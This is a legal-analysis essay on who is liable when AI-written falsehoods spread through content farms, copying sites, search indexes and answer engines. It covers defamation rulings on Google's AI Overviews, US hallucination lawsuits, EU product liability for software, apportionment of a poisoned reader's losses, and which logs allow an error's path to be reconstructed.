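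Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the original publisher of a false statement can be liable for repetitions that it intended, authorized or should reasonably have expected. In *McManus v Beckham* (2002), the singer Victoria Beckham had allegedly told customers in a memorabilia shop that an autograph of her husband's was fake, and newspapers spread the story. The Court of Appeal let the shop's owners pursue a claim for the damage the newspaper reports caused, but they would have to show that she realized, or should have realized, there was a significant risk that the press would repeat her remark. The case against B is easier, because B wanted search engines to find its pages.

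Company A's position is more unusual. Its model wrote the accusation, but B published the article without reading it, so B's visitors may have been the first people to see it. The botanist would need to show that A should have expected a customer to publish such text unread.

D might argue that nobody at D published anything. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), an English judge held that Google was not the publisher of the short extracts in its search results, because no person at Google helped choose their words. The botanist could reply that those extracts reproduced other people's sentences, whereas D's engine writes its own.

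American law also requires fault. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), private people have generally had to prove at least negligence. Public figures must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. A little-known botanist is probably a private person, though someone who campaigned publicly against eating the mushroom might count as a public figure on that subject.

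### Shields for online services

A forum or search engine could hardly operate if it were liable for every statement it carried. Lawmakers have therefore exempted many online services from the ordinary rules, but the American exemption is much broader than the European one.

US law largely reverses the repetition rule for online content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection continues after a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court protected AOL although Kenneth Zeran had told the company that messages posted in his name were fake. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's highest court protected a woman who had posted another person's article to internet newsgroups.

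A defendant loses this protection for information it helped to create. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court said that a website keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling of a user's message or shortens it. But if the website removes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork, it has helped to create the libel.

This test could help the copying sites, since their tools changed the wording of the accusation but not its substance. D can make a similar argument, because its engine found the accusation on five pages. If the engine had invented the accusation, it would resemble the editor who removes the "not".

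B could even argue that Company A provided the article. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a court protected AOL from liability even though AOL had paid Matt Drudge for the gossip column that contained the alleged libel. B's argument is weaker because B ordered this article from a writing tool, and a court could easily decide that whoever uses the tool creates the text. If B won, the subject of the article could sue only A.

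No US appeals court appears to have decided whether section 230 covers text that a language model composes. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the lawmakers who wrote the section, have said they don't think it does.

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects companies that store information at a user's request from liability if they don't know that the information is illegal and remove it quickly once they find out. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that search engines and many platforms are usually liable for other people's content only if they know of a violation and fail to act. The DSA still lets courts order a company to end a violation.

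B and the copying sites can't rely on Article 6, because they chose the text themselves and no user asked them to store it. C has a better claim to protection, since it only stores other people's pages. D's protection depends on whether the engine's answer counts as other people's information or as D's own statement.

### The Munich judgment

A Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), considered this question in case 26 O 869/26, decided on May 28, 2026. The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. In January, someone searched for the publishing house's online shop, and Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, invoices based on phone calls that had never happened, and demands for money that customers had already paid. It also linked the publishers to unrelated companies.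 The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later versions of the overview warned users not to confuse the publishing house with a dubious company.

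The publishers asked for an interim injunction, a quick order that does not require a full trial. The court therefore relied on documents and a sworn statement, and awarded no damages. It prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and refused to limit the order to Germany. But it let Google repeat the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

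German law distinguishes between someone who directly violates another person's rights and someone who merely contributes to a violation. Courts can order either one to stop without finding fault. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as mere contributors, which have to act only when someone notifies them of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The Munich court, however, held Google directly responsible for its overviews.

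One reason was that the overview used its own words. It answered the user's question, arranged the material under headings that no linked page had, and advised customers on what to do. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and was the only party able to influence its algorithms.

The court put the most weight on the fact that the overview contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the dubious company or accused them of frequently changing their name.

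Google could also have checked the overview against its sources without contacting the people who wrote them. The Federal Court had been lenient with search engines partly because they have no contact with the people who write the pages they list, and so can't easily investigate those pages. The court had also pointed out that the internet would be unusable without search engines, but users can find pages through a list of links without an overview.

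Finally, the court was concerned that the publishers would otherwise have no remedy. They couldn't sue the linked sites for claims those sites had never made. If Google only had to correct obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a falsehood that took some work to discover.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a front-page headline, which can make a newspaper liable even if the article inside would correct the false impression. It added that the feature would be far less useful if people had to check every link. Freedom of expression gave Google little protection, because an algorithm produced the overview and it did not express anyone's convictions. Article 6 of the DSA did not protect Google either, because the company had done more than store other people's content.

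The court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to check after a complaint could matter more to search companies than the question of whose words an overview contains.

### The Berlin judgment

Four days later, a Berlin court described the same feature very differently in case 52 O 62/26 eV (LG Berlin II, 2026). When users asked for "scent twins" of a perfume group's brands, AI Overviews and AI Mode (a version of Google's search that answers follow-up questions) listed cheap imitations. A company in the group sued under trademark and unfair competition law and lost.

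The Berlin judges found that an ordinary user recognizes these texts as summaries of search results and doesn't expect Google to create its own content. They also found that Google does not steer what the summaries contain, because that depends on what other people have published. This second finding is hard to reconcile with the Munich finding that only Google could influence the algorithms.

The results are easier to reconcile because the courts applied different legal tests. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the sign in its own commercial communication, and users of a search engine are unlikely to think that Google is selling the perfumes it lists. But a false accusation of fraud damages its victim whether or not the publisher is advertising anything. The perfume company also made clear that it wasn't suing Google for ignoring a complaint. The Berlin judges found that the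 texts summarized pages that did compare the perfumes, whereas the Munich overview contained an invented connection.

Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and cites in support the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat AI companies as having authored everything their models produce. This seems weak support to me, because the code concerns transparency and risk management, and a company can meet all its duties under it and still publish a libel.

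### Later rulings and Google's appeal

On September 24, 2026, a regional court in Aachen followed the Munich approach in a case very similar to the botanist's. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes how AI Mode confused a doctor with another former professor. It falsely reported that the doctor had been suspended by his employer, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits. He wrote to Google the day he learned of this, but Google told him it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter also failed.

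The court issued an interim injunction (8 O 268/26) less than four weeks after the doctor learned of the error. It held Google responsible for the answers because Google provided the AI search, and noted that Google had known of the problem and refused to act. The judges wrote that checking would have been easy, because Google's own AI would have detected the error if Google had given it the doctor's objections.

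Other German courts have dealt with AI statements under different laws. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes the rulings from Munich, Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm as converging on the same result. In 2025, the Hamburg court held that a claim invented by a chatbot violated personality rights, which protect the reputation of people and companies in Germany. But the Frankfurt case gives the convergence view only limited support. Plastic surgeons sued over an AI Overview on penis enlargement and lost because the text was "ultimately not false" in context, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. The court said only that a false overview might violate competition law.

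Google said it would appeal against the Munich judgment, as Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. No appeal decision appears to have been published. German interim proceedings can't go beyond the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice will not hear this case unless the parties begin ordinary proceedings.

The Federal Court may consider AI statements sooner through the Hamm case, where the judges allowed a further appeal. A consumer association sued a cosmetic clinic over statements by the chatbot on the clinic's website, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Even if the Federal Court holds the clinic liable, D could argue that a company's chatbot's statements about that company are different from an engine's summaries of other people's pages.

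### When the falsehood is already in the sources

In the Munich case, the link to the dubious company first appeared in Google's overview. Google responded to the ruling by saying that its overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That description fits D's engine in the botanist's case, because the false conviction was already on all five pages.

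D would therefore have a better defense than Google had. The Munich court gave the most weight to the fact that Google had added an accusation of its own, which D did not do. The botanist can also sue B and the copying sites, because they published the accusation. Comparing the answer with its sources would not have revealed the error, because all five pages agreed with it. Only the engine's use of its own words still counts against D. German courts are supposed to be cautious about finding that a company has adopted someone else's statement, so a court could treat the answer as a search result in a new format.

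The botanist's best reply comes from the LG München I judgment. Some of the claims about the publishers, such as that they ignored letters and demanded payment twice, may have come from customer reviews. Google lost on these too, because the court held that it had adopted the reviewers' claims by basing its own statements on them. Because the claims were so damaging, Google had to show that they were true, and a few reviews by unknown people were not enough. By the same reasoning, D would have to show that the botanist had a conviction, and five web pages without a court record would not be enough.

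Suing the websites instead would also be of limited use. Their owners may be anonymous, abroad or without money. D's engine needs only two agreeing pages, so the botanist would have to get four of the five removed before the answer changed. A single order against D would stop the answer immediately.

I think the botanist would probably get an injunction against D, though a court that followed the Berlin reasoning could refuse one if the botanist had never complained to D. After a complaint, the two approaches should lead to the same result. The botanist could send D an official certificate showing no criminal convictions, which would make the falsehood obvious enough even under the lenient rule for search engines.

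The disagreement therefore matters most for the time before D received a complaint, when the botanist may have lost work without knowing why. Even if the answer counts as D's own statement, the botanist can get damages for that period under German law only if D was at fault. The botanist would have to argue that it was careless to treat two agreeing pages as confirmation when websites often copy each other.

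### American cases

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was false and never published it. In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds. It found that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the text as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he knew. It also found that Walters had failed to prove negligence or actual malice, and Walters admitted that he suffered no actual loss.

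The decision gives AI companies only limited help, because it doesn't bind other courts and leaves open what happens if someone believes a false answer and acts on it, as the reader did with D's. But the part about negligence could make the botanist's case difficult. The court did not accept that an error alone proves carelessness, so the botanist would need evidence of what a reasonable company would have done to detect copied pages.

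*Wolf River Electric v. Google* could provide the missing test of actual loss. The Minnesota solar company sued in 2025 because an AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices. It says customers canceled contracts as a result and claims more than $100 million in damages. According to the company, the pages Google cited did not contain the accusation. The case is therefore closer to the Munich case than to the botanist's, and a victory for Wolf River would not settle whether a search engine is liable when it accurately repeats a false statement from its sources. No ruling on the merits appears to have been published.

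*Battle v. Microsoft* arose because Bing's AI search combined information about the aerospace expert Jeffery Battle and a convicted terrorist with a similar name. The facts are much like those of the Aachen case, but in 2024 a federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of service, without ruling on the defamation claim.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its AI systems had falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes and had invented news articles as sources. Starbuck is well known, so he will probably have to prove actual malice. That is difficult when a program wrote the words, because the test requires knowledge that a statement is false or doubts about its truth, and a program has neither. A claimant has to show that the company's staff had that knowledge or those doubts, for example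 by proving that the company kept publishing a claim after learning that it was false. Starbuck alleges that he had warned Google.

In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational". The article's subtitle refers to a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker", so the theory apparently relies on what Google's own AI wrote about the company. I doubt this would be good evidence by itself, because a model that invents crimes can also invent an account of its maker's intentions. Google's internal emails and complaint records would be much better evidence of what its staff knew.

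If the botanist sued D in the United States, D could argue, as in *Walters*, that it wasn't negligent, and that section 230 protects it anyway because B supplied the accusation. None of these four suits has tested the section 230 argument on facts like the botanist's, where the accusation really was in the sources.

### Dave Fanning's case

A case in Ireland involved more of the chain. In October 2023, Microsoft's news portal MSN carried an article about a prominent Irish broadcaster facing trial for alleged sexual misconduct. The article showed a photograph of Dave Fanning, a well-known radio presenter who had nothing to do with the trial. It came from BNN Breaking, a news site. Former employees told The New York Times that BNN used AI to rewrite other outlets' stories. Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft.

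Like the false story about the botanist, this one came from a site that used AI to rewrite text. A much larger company then showed it to readers who had never heard of the original publisher. It isn't clear whether software or a person chose the photograph. MSN carried BNN's article unchanged, whereas D's engine combined several pages into a new text.

Under the repetition rule, BNN and Microsoft are each liable for what they published. BNN can't avoid liability by blaming its software, and Microsoft can't avoid it because the article carried BNN's name. Irish law has a defense for innocent distributors who took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a libel. To use this defense, Microsoft would have to explain what it checked before adding BNN to its portal.

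Microsoft could also invoke the EU's hosting protection, which was nearly the same in 2023 as it is under the DSA. But the EU's highest court has limited that protection to companies that play a neutral role. A portal that selects its publishers and promotes their articles is arguably not neutral, even if an algorithm chooses each article.

No judgment in Fanning's case appears to have been published. If an Irish court holds Microsoft liable for carrying an unchanged article, D will find it hard to argue that it should be treated more leniently for rewriting one. If Microsoft wins because it only hosted BNN's work, D can't simply rely on that result, because no user or publisher gave D the finished answer to store.

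## Who pays for a physical injury, and how is the loss divided?

To recover the 100,000 euros in medical costs and lost earnings, the poisoned reader has to show that a company was careless or supplied something unsafe. Unlike the botanist, the reader can't sue for defamation, because a false statement about a mushroom doesn't defame anyone.

The first kind of claim is negligence. The second is strict product liability, under which the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If a defective lemonade bottle explodes and injures you, the manufacturer has to pay even if it was careful.

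Reasonable care may protect Company A against a negligence claim, but under strict liability A would have to argue that a model that occasionally invents facts is not defective. The reader would first have to show that strict liability applies, and courts have long been reluctant to treat bad information as a defective product.

### A mushroom guide and an aeronautical chart

The closest American precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. They claimed negligence and also argued that the book was a defective product. The court distinguished the book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not.

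The court's main reason was that strict liability would deter authors. Few people would write about cutting trees or keeping bees if they had to pay for every reader's injury, even when they had been careful. The court preferred to accept that "words and ideas have wings we cannot clip". The plaintiffs suggested limiting strict liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but the judges saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live.

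The plaintiffs' best argument came from four earlier cases about aeronautical charts published by Jeppesen. Courts had treated these charts as products, although a chart is also information on paper. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), the chart omitted the highest land near a landing site. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court held Jeppesen liable even though it had accurately reproduced the US government's faulty landing procedure.

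The Ninth Circuit compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use one. A compass can be dangerous simply because it misdirects its owner. The court added that software might also be like a compass if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

D's engine produces prose about mushrooms, like the encyclopedia, but it answers one person's question at the moment of need, like an instrument. The reader would have a stronger case against how the engine works than against what its answer said. An engine that is supposed to repeat only confirmed claims, but counts copies as confirmation, resembles a compass that points the wrong way. D would reply that its engine counted two agreeing pages as intended, so the reader would have to challenge the design itself. *Brocklesby* would help the reader, because it shows that faithfully reproducing someone else's mistake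 is not always a defense.

American courts may be becoming more open to claims like the reader's. Hilbert (2026) notes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that at least one court has treated an entire AI chatbot as a product, in a case about a teenager's suicide. But that claim concerned the chatbot's design and its effect on a vulnerable user, not a factual error that came from other people's web pages.

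### A newspaper's horseradish cure

European law reached a similar position in a case that arose from a typing error. On December 31, 2016, an Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A woman left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

A woman injured after following a newspaper's inaccurate advice about using horseradish lost her strict liability claim in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). The judges considered the advice a service and the newspaper the medium that carried it. The advice was about horseradish rather than the newspaper, so its inaccuracy didn't make the newspaper unsafe. She could still sue under national rules that require fault.

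That judgment concerned a directive from 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces it and makes software a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. But its introductory recitals exclude information, such as the content of media files and e-books. B's article is information, so neither B nor the four sites that copied it should be strictly liable for it.

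An answer engine is harder to classify because it is software that produces information. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes treating a platform like the newspaper if its AI system merely shows a user someone's old post, unchanged, with the wrong time for a horseradish treatment. Under this proposal, if the system instead generates a recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, strict liability applies because the system's own functioning has caused the injury. Strict liability also applies if the system has learned to pick the post with the longest treatment time when many correct posts are available.

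D's engine wrote its own text, as in the second example, but the error was already in its sources. The third example fits better because the fault lay in how the engine selected information, though the match is imperfect because it had no correct pages to choose from. D could say that any engine would have found the same five pages. The reader could answer that a better engine would have identified them as one source and would not have called the mushroom edible.

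The directive doesn't cover services as such, so the European Law Institute also has to distinguish software from services. It does this by asking who really uses the software, just as a driver uses a car but a taxi passenger buys a service. For a chatbot, this depends on who chose it for the task, who decided when to run it, who typed the request and who first judged the result. In the mushroom case the reader did all four, so D's engine looks like a product. The Institute calls its view tentative until the Court of Justice rules.

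Its reasoning has an odd result. A could be strictly liable for the false claim because its model generated it, while B, which published the claim without reading it, could be liable only if it was careless.

### What the new directive would give the reader

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An engine that D launched before then stays under the old rules, which did not mention software, unless D later modifies it so substantially that it counts as a new product. An ordinary update would not be enough. The directive applies even if D's engine is free to use, provided that D offers it as part of a business.

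A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so D's notice that answers may be wrong would give it little protection. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products on this one, and those other products should include pages written by other companies' models. But the public isn't entitled to perfect safety, and the European Law Institute points out that some software errors are unavoidable. National courts will have to decide how many false answers about poisonous mushrooms make a product defective.

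The reader can recover medical costs and lost earnings because they result from a personal injury. The botanist can't recover for lost work because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation.

More than one company can be liable. If D had bought the language model inside its engine from a supplier and that model was defective, both D and the supplier would be liable. C's index might also be a component of the engine, because the engine can't find pages without it. The European Union counts a digital service as part of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without that service, and gives the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. If a court found the index defective, D could have to pay for C's failure as well as its own. A's writing model is not a component of D's engine, because the two companies never connected their systems,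 so the reader would have to sue A as the maker of a separate defective product.

The directive also makes the reader's claim easier to prove. Once the reader has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order D to disclose relevant records. The court must presume that the engine was defective if D refuses, if the engine broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned. It must also presume causation if the defect is established and typically leads to this kind of harm. A tendency to call poisonous mushrooms edible surely leads to this kind of harm.

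If the case is so technical that the reader would also face excessive difficulty proving it after D has disclosed its records, the reader need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. D can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The European Law Institute expects the last one to help when defective software is only one element in a chain of digital events. But a defendant must disclose only what it has, so suing D would not produce the request that B sent to A's model.

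Finally, a court may not reduce D's liability because someone else's act or omission, such as B's careless publishing, also contributed to the injury. D can, however, ask for a reduction if the reader was careless.

These rules leave a large gap when software only prompts a person to cause the harm, as when the reader chose to eat the mushroom. The European Law Institute notes that national law decides when the company is liable in such cases. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

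### Where the directive is in force

A directive tells governments what laws to pass and doesn't directly bind private companies. If a country misses the December 9, 2026 deadline, an injured person there can't rely on the directive against D. National courts must still interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the state may owe compensation for its delay.

Several countries will probably be late in transposing the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary as finished and found no significant progress in thirteen countries, including France, Spain and Poland. The German parliament passed its law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung*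 (2026) reported that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4.

The national laws will also differ. The Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficult proof, so a reader in Stockholm might need to show less than one in Berlin. Finland also rejects a defense that most countries keep, which frees a manufacturer from liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defense would hardly help A or D, because researchers have published plenty about invented facts and copied pages.

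The United Kingdom has left the EU, but Northern Ireland will implement the directive under its special arrangements, according to Faegre Drinker. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies in the rest of the country. It defines a product as goods or electricity, so it probably doesn't cover an online answer engine, and the reader would have to prove negligence. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

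### Dividing 100,000 euros

Suppose the reader sues and a court finds A, B and D liable. It assigns 10% of the fault to A, 40% to B, 40% to D and 10% to the reader, who ate a wild mushroom relying on a single answer. For simplicity, this example assumes that C and the copying sites were not at fault. The degrees of responsibility calculated earlier are not shares of fault. Judges and juries set those shares by comparing how badly each party behaved and how much its conduct contributed to the injury.

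If everyone could pay, the reader would bear 10,000 euros, A would pay 10,000, and B and D would pay 40,000 each. But B is bankrupt and has nothing left, so someone else has to bear its 40,000.

Under joint and several liability, the reader can demand the full 90,000 from any liable company, and D would be the obvious choice. D can then bring a contribution claim against another liable company for that company's share. German law, for example, makes the remaining debtors cover a share that can't be collected. If A and D divide the 90,000 in proportion to their fault, which is one to four, A pays 18,000 and D pays 72,000.

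Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share. The reader collects 10,000 from A and 40,000 from D, and bears the remaining 50,000 of the loss.

The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, an American model law from 1977, is a compromise. Everyone at fault, including the victim, shares the missing part, so A, D and the reader would split B's 40,000 in the ratio 1:4:1.

| Rule, with B bankrupt | A pays | D pays | Reader recovers | Reader bears |
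|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | 18,000 | 72,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Several-only | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Missing share divided among all at fault | 6,667 more than its own share, or 16,667 | 26,667 more than its own share, or 66,667 | 83,333 | 16,667 |

Critics usually object that joint and several liability punishes whoever has money. D was 40% at fault but pays 72% of the loss. If D went bankrupt too, A would have to pay 90,000 euros despite being only 10% at fault. Texas therefore generally limits joint liability to defendants with more than half of the responsibility. None of the companies here reaches that threshold, so in Texas the reader would get 50,000 euros. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but makes each defendant liable only for its own share of losses such as pain and suffering.

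The complaint is fair in A's case, but several-only liability works especially badly in long chains because each defendant can reduce its own payment by blaming someone who isn't in court. If D persuades the jury that the four copying sites deserve half of D's 40%, or 5% each, and nobody can find their owners, the reader's recovery falls from 50,000 to 30,000 euros, although the injury and the engine are the same. Under joint and several liability, it stays at 90,000 euros.

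The new directive rules out several-only liability for companies liable under it. D has to pay the full 90,000 even if B is liable only for negligence, because B's contribution can't reduce D's liability to the reader.

### Settling up between strangers

Joint and several liability protects the injured person by making the companies divide the loss among themselves afterwards. In an ordinary supply chain, the companies have usually agreed in advance how to divide it. If a hospital's transcription supplier causes a wrong dose, their contract may include an indemnity (a promise to cover the hospital's losses) and a cap on how much the supplier must pay. The new directive lets a small software company agree with its customer that the customer won't pass a loss back to it, but the injured person can still sue both.

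A and D have no such contract, so D has to rely on the general law of contribution, which in England lets a court award whatever is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility. To recover anything, D must find A, show that A's model wrote the article and prove that A would have been liable to the reader. A's share might be only 18,000 euros, and lawyers and experts could easily cost D more than that.

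B has a contract with A, and A's terms of service may require B to cover any claims that arise from publishing the model's text. That promise is worth little once B is bankrupt. It also doesn't bind the reader or D, so A can't use it to refuse to pay either of them.

D will probably pay nearly everything without pursuing the other companies. This may be tolerable if D answers millions of questions and can spread the cost. But A then has no financial reason to make its model more reliable, because a rule for dividing the loss only influences companies that someone can afford to sue.

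### When nobody knows which model wrote the article

B may have deleted its records before it went bankrupt, so any of several developers' models could have produced the text. California's highest court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Pregnant women had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriages, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and by then few of the daughters could tell which one had made their mothers' pills.

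The court introduced market-share liability. If the claimant sued manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market, each had to pay in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills that caused the injury. A company would pay some people harmed by another company's pills, but over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had caused. The court later limited each manufacturer's liability to its own share (several liability), so the shares of missing manufacturers remain unpaid.

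In the mushroom case, suppose three developers supply content farms, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. If the developers' part of the loss is 10,000 euros, they would pay 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 euros.

The strongest argument against dividing the loss by market share is that language models are not interchangeable. All DES had the same formula, so each company's market share was a fair estimate of its share of the harm. But some language models produce fabricated claims far more often than others. Suppose the three models put a dangerous fabrication into 1, 2 and 5 of every 100 articles on wild food. Multiplying each developer's market share by its model's error rate gives the ratio 50 to 60 to 100, and the payments change to about 2,380, 2,860 and 4,760 euros. The smallest developer now pays the most, which is fair if its model causes the most harm.

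This correction would reward developers of reliable models, but courts would need error rates on the relevant subject for the versions in use at the time, as well as sales figures for a market that includes free models anyone can download and run privately. American courts have mostly refused to extend market-share liability beyond DES, and would probably consider a writing model a poor candidate. A developer that kept records of its output, and could show that the article was not among them, would at least have a way to avoid liability.

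### Other ways to pay for the harm

One proposal is to place the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. This could well be D, because one good method for detecting copies would protect its users from all the content farms, whereas each farm would have to hire its own editor. The rule would also spare courts from calculating percentages.

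Its weakness is that the cheapest precaution may require action by two companies. For example, B's label for unreviewed articles works only if D's engine acts on it, but if D always pays, B has no reason to add the label. A court would also have to compare costs that only the companies know, and the result could change whenever the technology changes.

Others would divide responsibility by what each company did and could have done. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) propose that regulators consider each company's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". They argue that no company in an AI supply chain sees the whole chain, so placing every duty on one makes it answer for things it can't know or control. Although they write about regulation rather than damages, a court could use the same criteria. These criteria would support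 large shares for B, which controlled publication, and D, which could compare the pages.

Hilbert would grade each party, from the people who set a model's training objective to the person who typed the request, by how specifically its intentions shaped the output and how foreseeable the harm was. Where the contributions can't be separated, he accepts joint and several liability. His scheme describes the layers of a single system, so here it would have to be applied twice, once to A's model and once to D's engine, with B's decision to publish in between.

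Dividing the loss this way seems the fairest of the proposals, but it requires evidence that strangers don't share with each other. Hilbert acknowledges that each company's contribution is difficult to prove. He suggests borrowing from Superfund, the US program for cleaning up toxic waste, which puts the burden of proof on the polluters. A company usually has to pay for the whole cleanup unless it can show that its part of the damage is separable. Even a fair division would not cover B's 40,000-euro shortfall.

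Compulsory insurance could compensate victims when the responsible company is bankrupt. Most countries require drivers to carry insurance, and many have a fund for victims of uninsured drivers. Nuclear operators in the United States contribute to a common pool, which Hilbert cites as a model. If B had carried insurance, its bankruptcy would not have kept the reader from being paid. The insurer might also have raised the premium once it learned that nobody at B read the articles, giving B a reason to hire an editor.

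An insurance requirement would be hard to enforce because the companies most likely to go bankrupt are also the easiest to hide. Police can stop an uninsured car, but a content farm can operate anonymously from another country. Insurers may also struggle to price the risk to A. A fire insurer can rely on most houses not burning on the same day, but one flaw in a popular model could put the same false claim into thousands of articles at once.

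A no-fault fund would pay the reader without requiring proof that any company was careless. The American vaccine fund gets its money from a tax on each dose and presumes that the vaccine caused certain injuries. Hilbert reports that roughly 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A comparable fund for answer engines might charge a tenth of a cent per answer. Ten billion answers would raise 10 million euros, enough for 100 losses like the reader's. The European Union already allows member states to set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products who can't get compensation because nobody can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

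But the administrators of a vaccine fund know who received a dose and which injuries to look for. An answer engine gives advice on almost any subject, so a fund's administrators would need to decide which bad outcomes count. A flat charge would also cost a company with a careful engine as much as a company with a careless one. The fund could charge more to companies whose answers lead to more claims, but it would then have to pay to investigate which system caused each injury, an expense it was supposed to avoid.

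For the mushroom case, joint and several liability for A and D would probably work best, combined with compulsory insurance for both and a small fund for cases where no solvent company is liable. D's insurer would handle many such claims, so it could afford to pursue A when the evidence was good, whereas D would rarely do so over one reader's claim. This would still be hard on a developer with 10% of the fault if the other companies had disappeared. But A can insure against that risk in advance, while the reader, who has never heard of B, cannot insure against B's bankruptcy.

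## Can the path of an error be reconstructed afterwards?

After paying the reader, D can recover A's share only if it can show that A's model wrote the article. D's investigators would have to trace the answer back through the five pages to a request that someone at B sent months earlier. D holds the records for the first step, but the later steps depend on records held by other companies, which may have deleted them.

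### What each link could still hold

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that investigators should collect after an AI agent is involved in harm. Activity logs contain the prompts, any outside text the model received, its written reasoning, its output and the time of each. System documentation identifies the exact version, its settings and recent changes. Tool records show what the agent asked each tool to do and what the tool returned. Because logs can contain private information, a company would include only redacted logs in its incident report and keep the full logs for investigators who ask for them.

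For D's engine, this means the reader's question, the search queries, the model version and the text of the five pages as the engine received it. Web addresses alone would be a poor substitute for the text, because the owners may have changed or removed the pages since.

| Link | Useful evidence | Who holds it | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's answer | Chat history or a screenshot | The reader and D | Until they delete it |
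| D's engine | Queries, retrieved text, model version | D | As long as D's own policy allows |
| C's index | Dates of visits, text found | C | Perhaps only until the next visit replaces it |
| Four copies | The pages, and what went into the rewriting tools | Site owners, tool companies, web archives | Until deletion, or longer if an archive saved the page |
| Content farm B | Prompt, account with A, invoices | B or whoever handles its bankruptcy | Uncertain once B has closed |
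| A's writing model | Request, output, customer account | A | Possibly a few weeks |

The earliest records may be the first to disappear. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Suppose A has the same default, B orders and publishes the article on March 1, and the reader falls ill on June 1. A would have deleted its record of the request at the end of March, two months before anyone had a reason to investigate. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage once an investigation seems necessary, but by then this record would be gone. They also suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, which would help if A counted advice about wild food as risky, but A would then store more of its customers' private requests.

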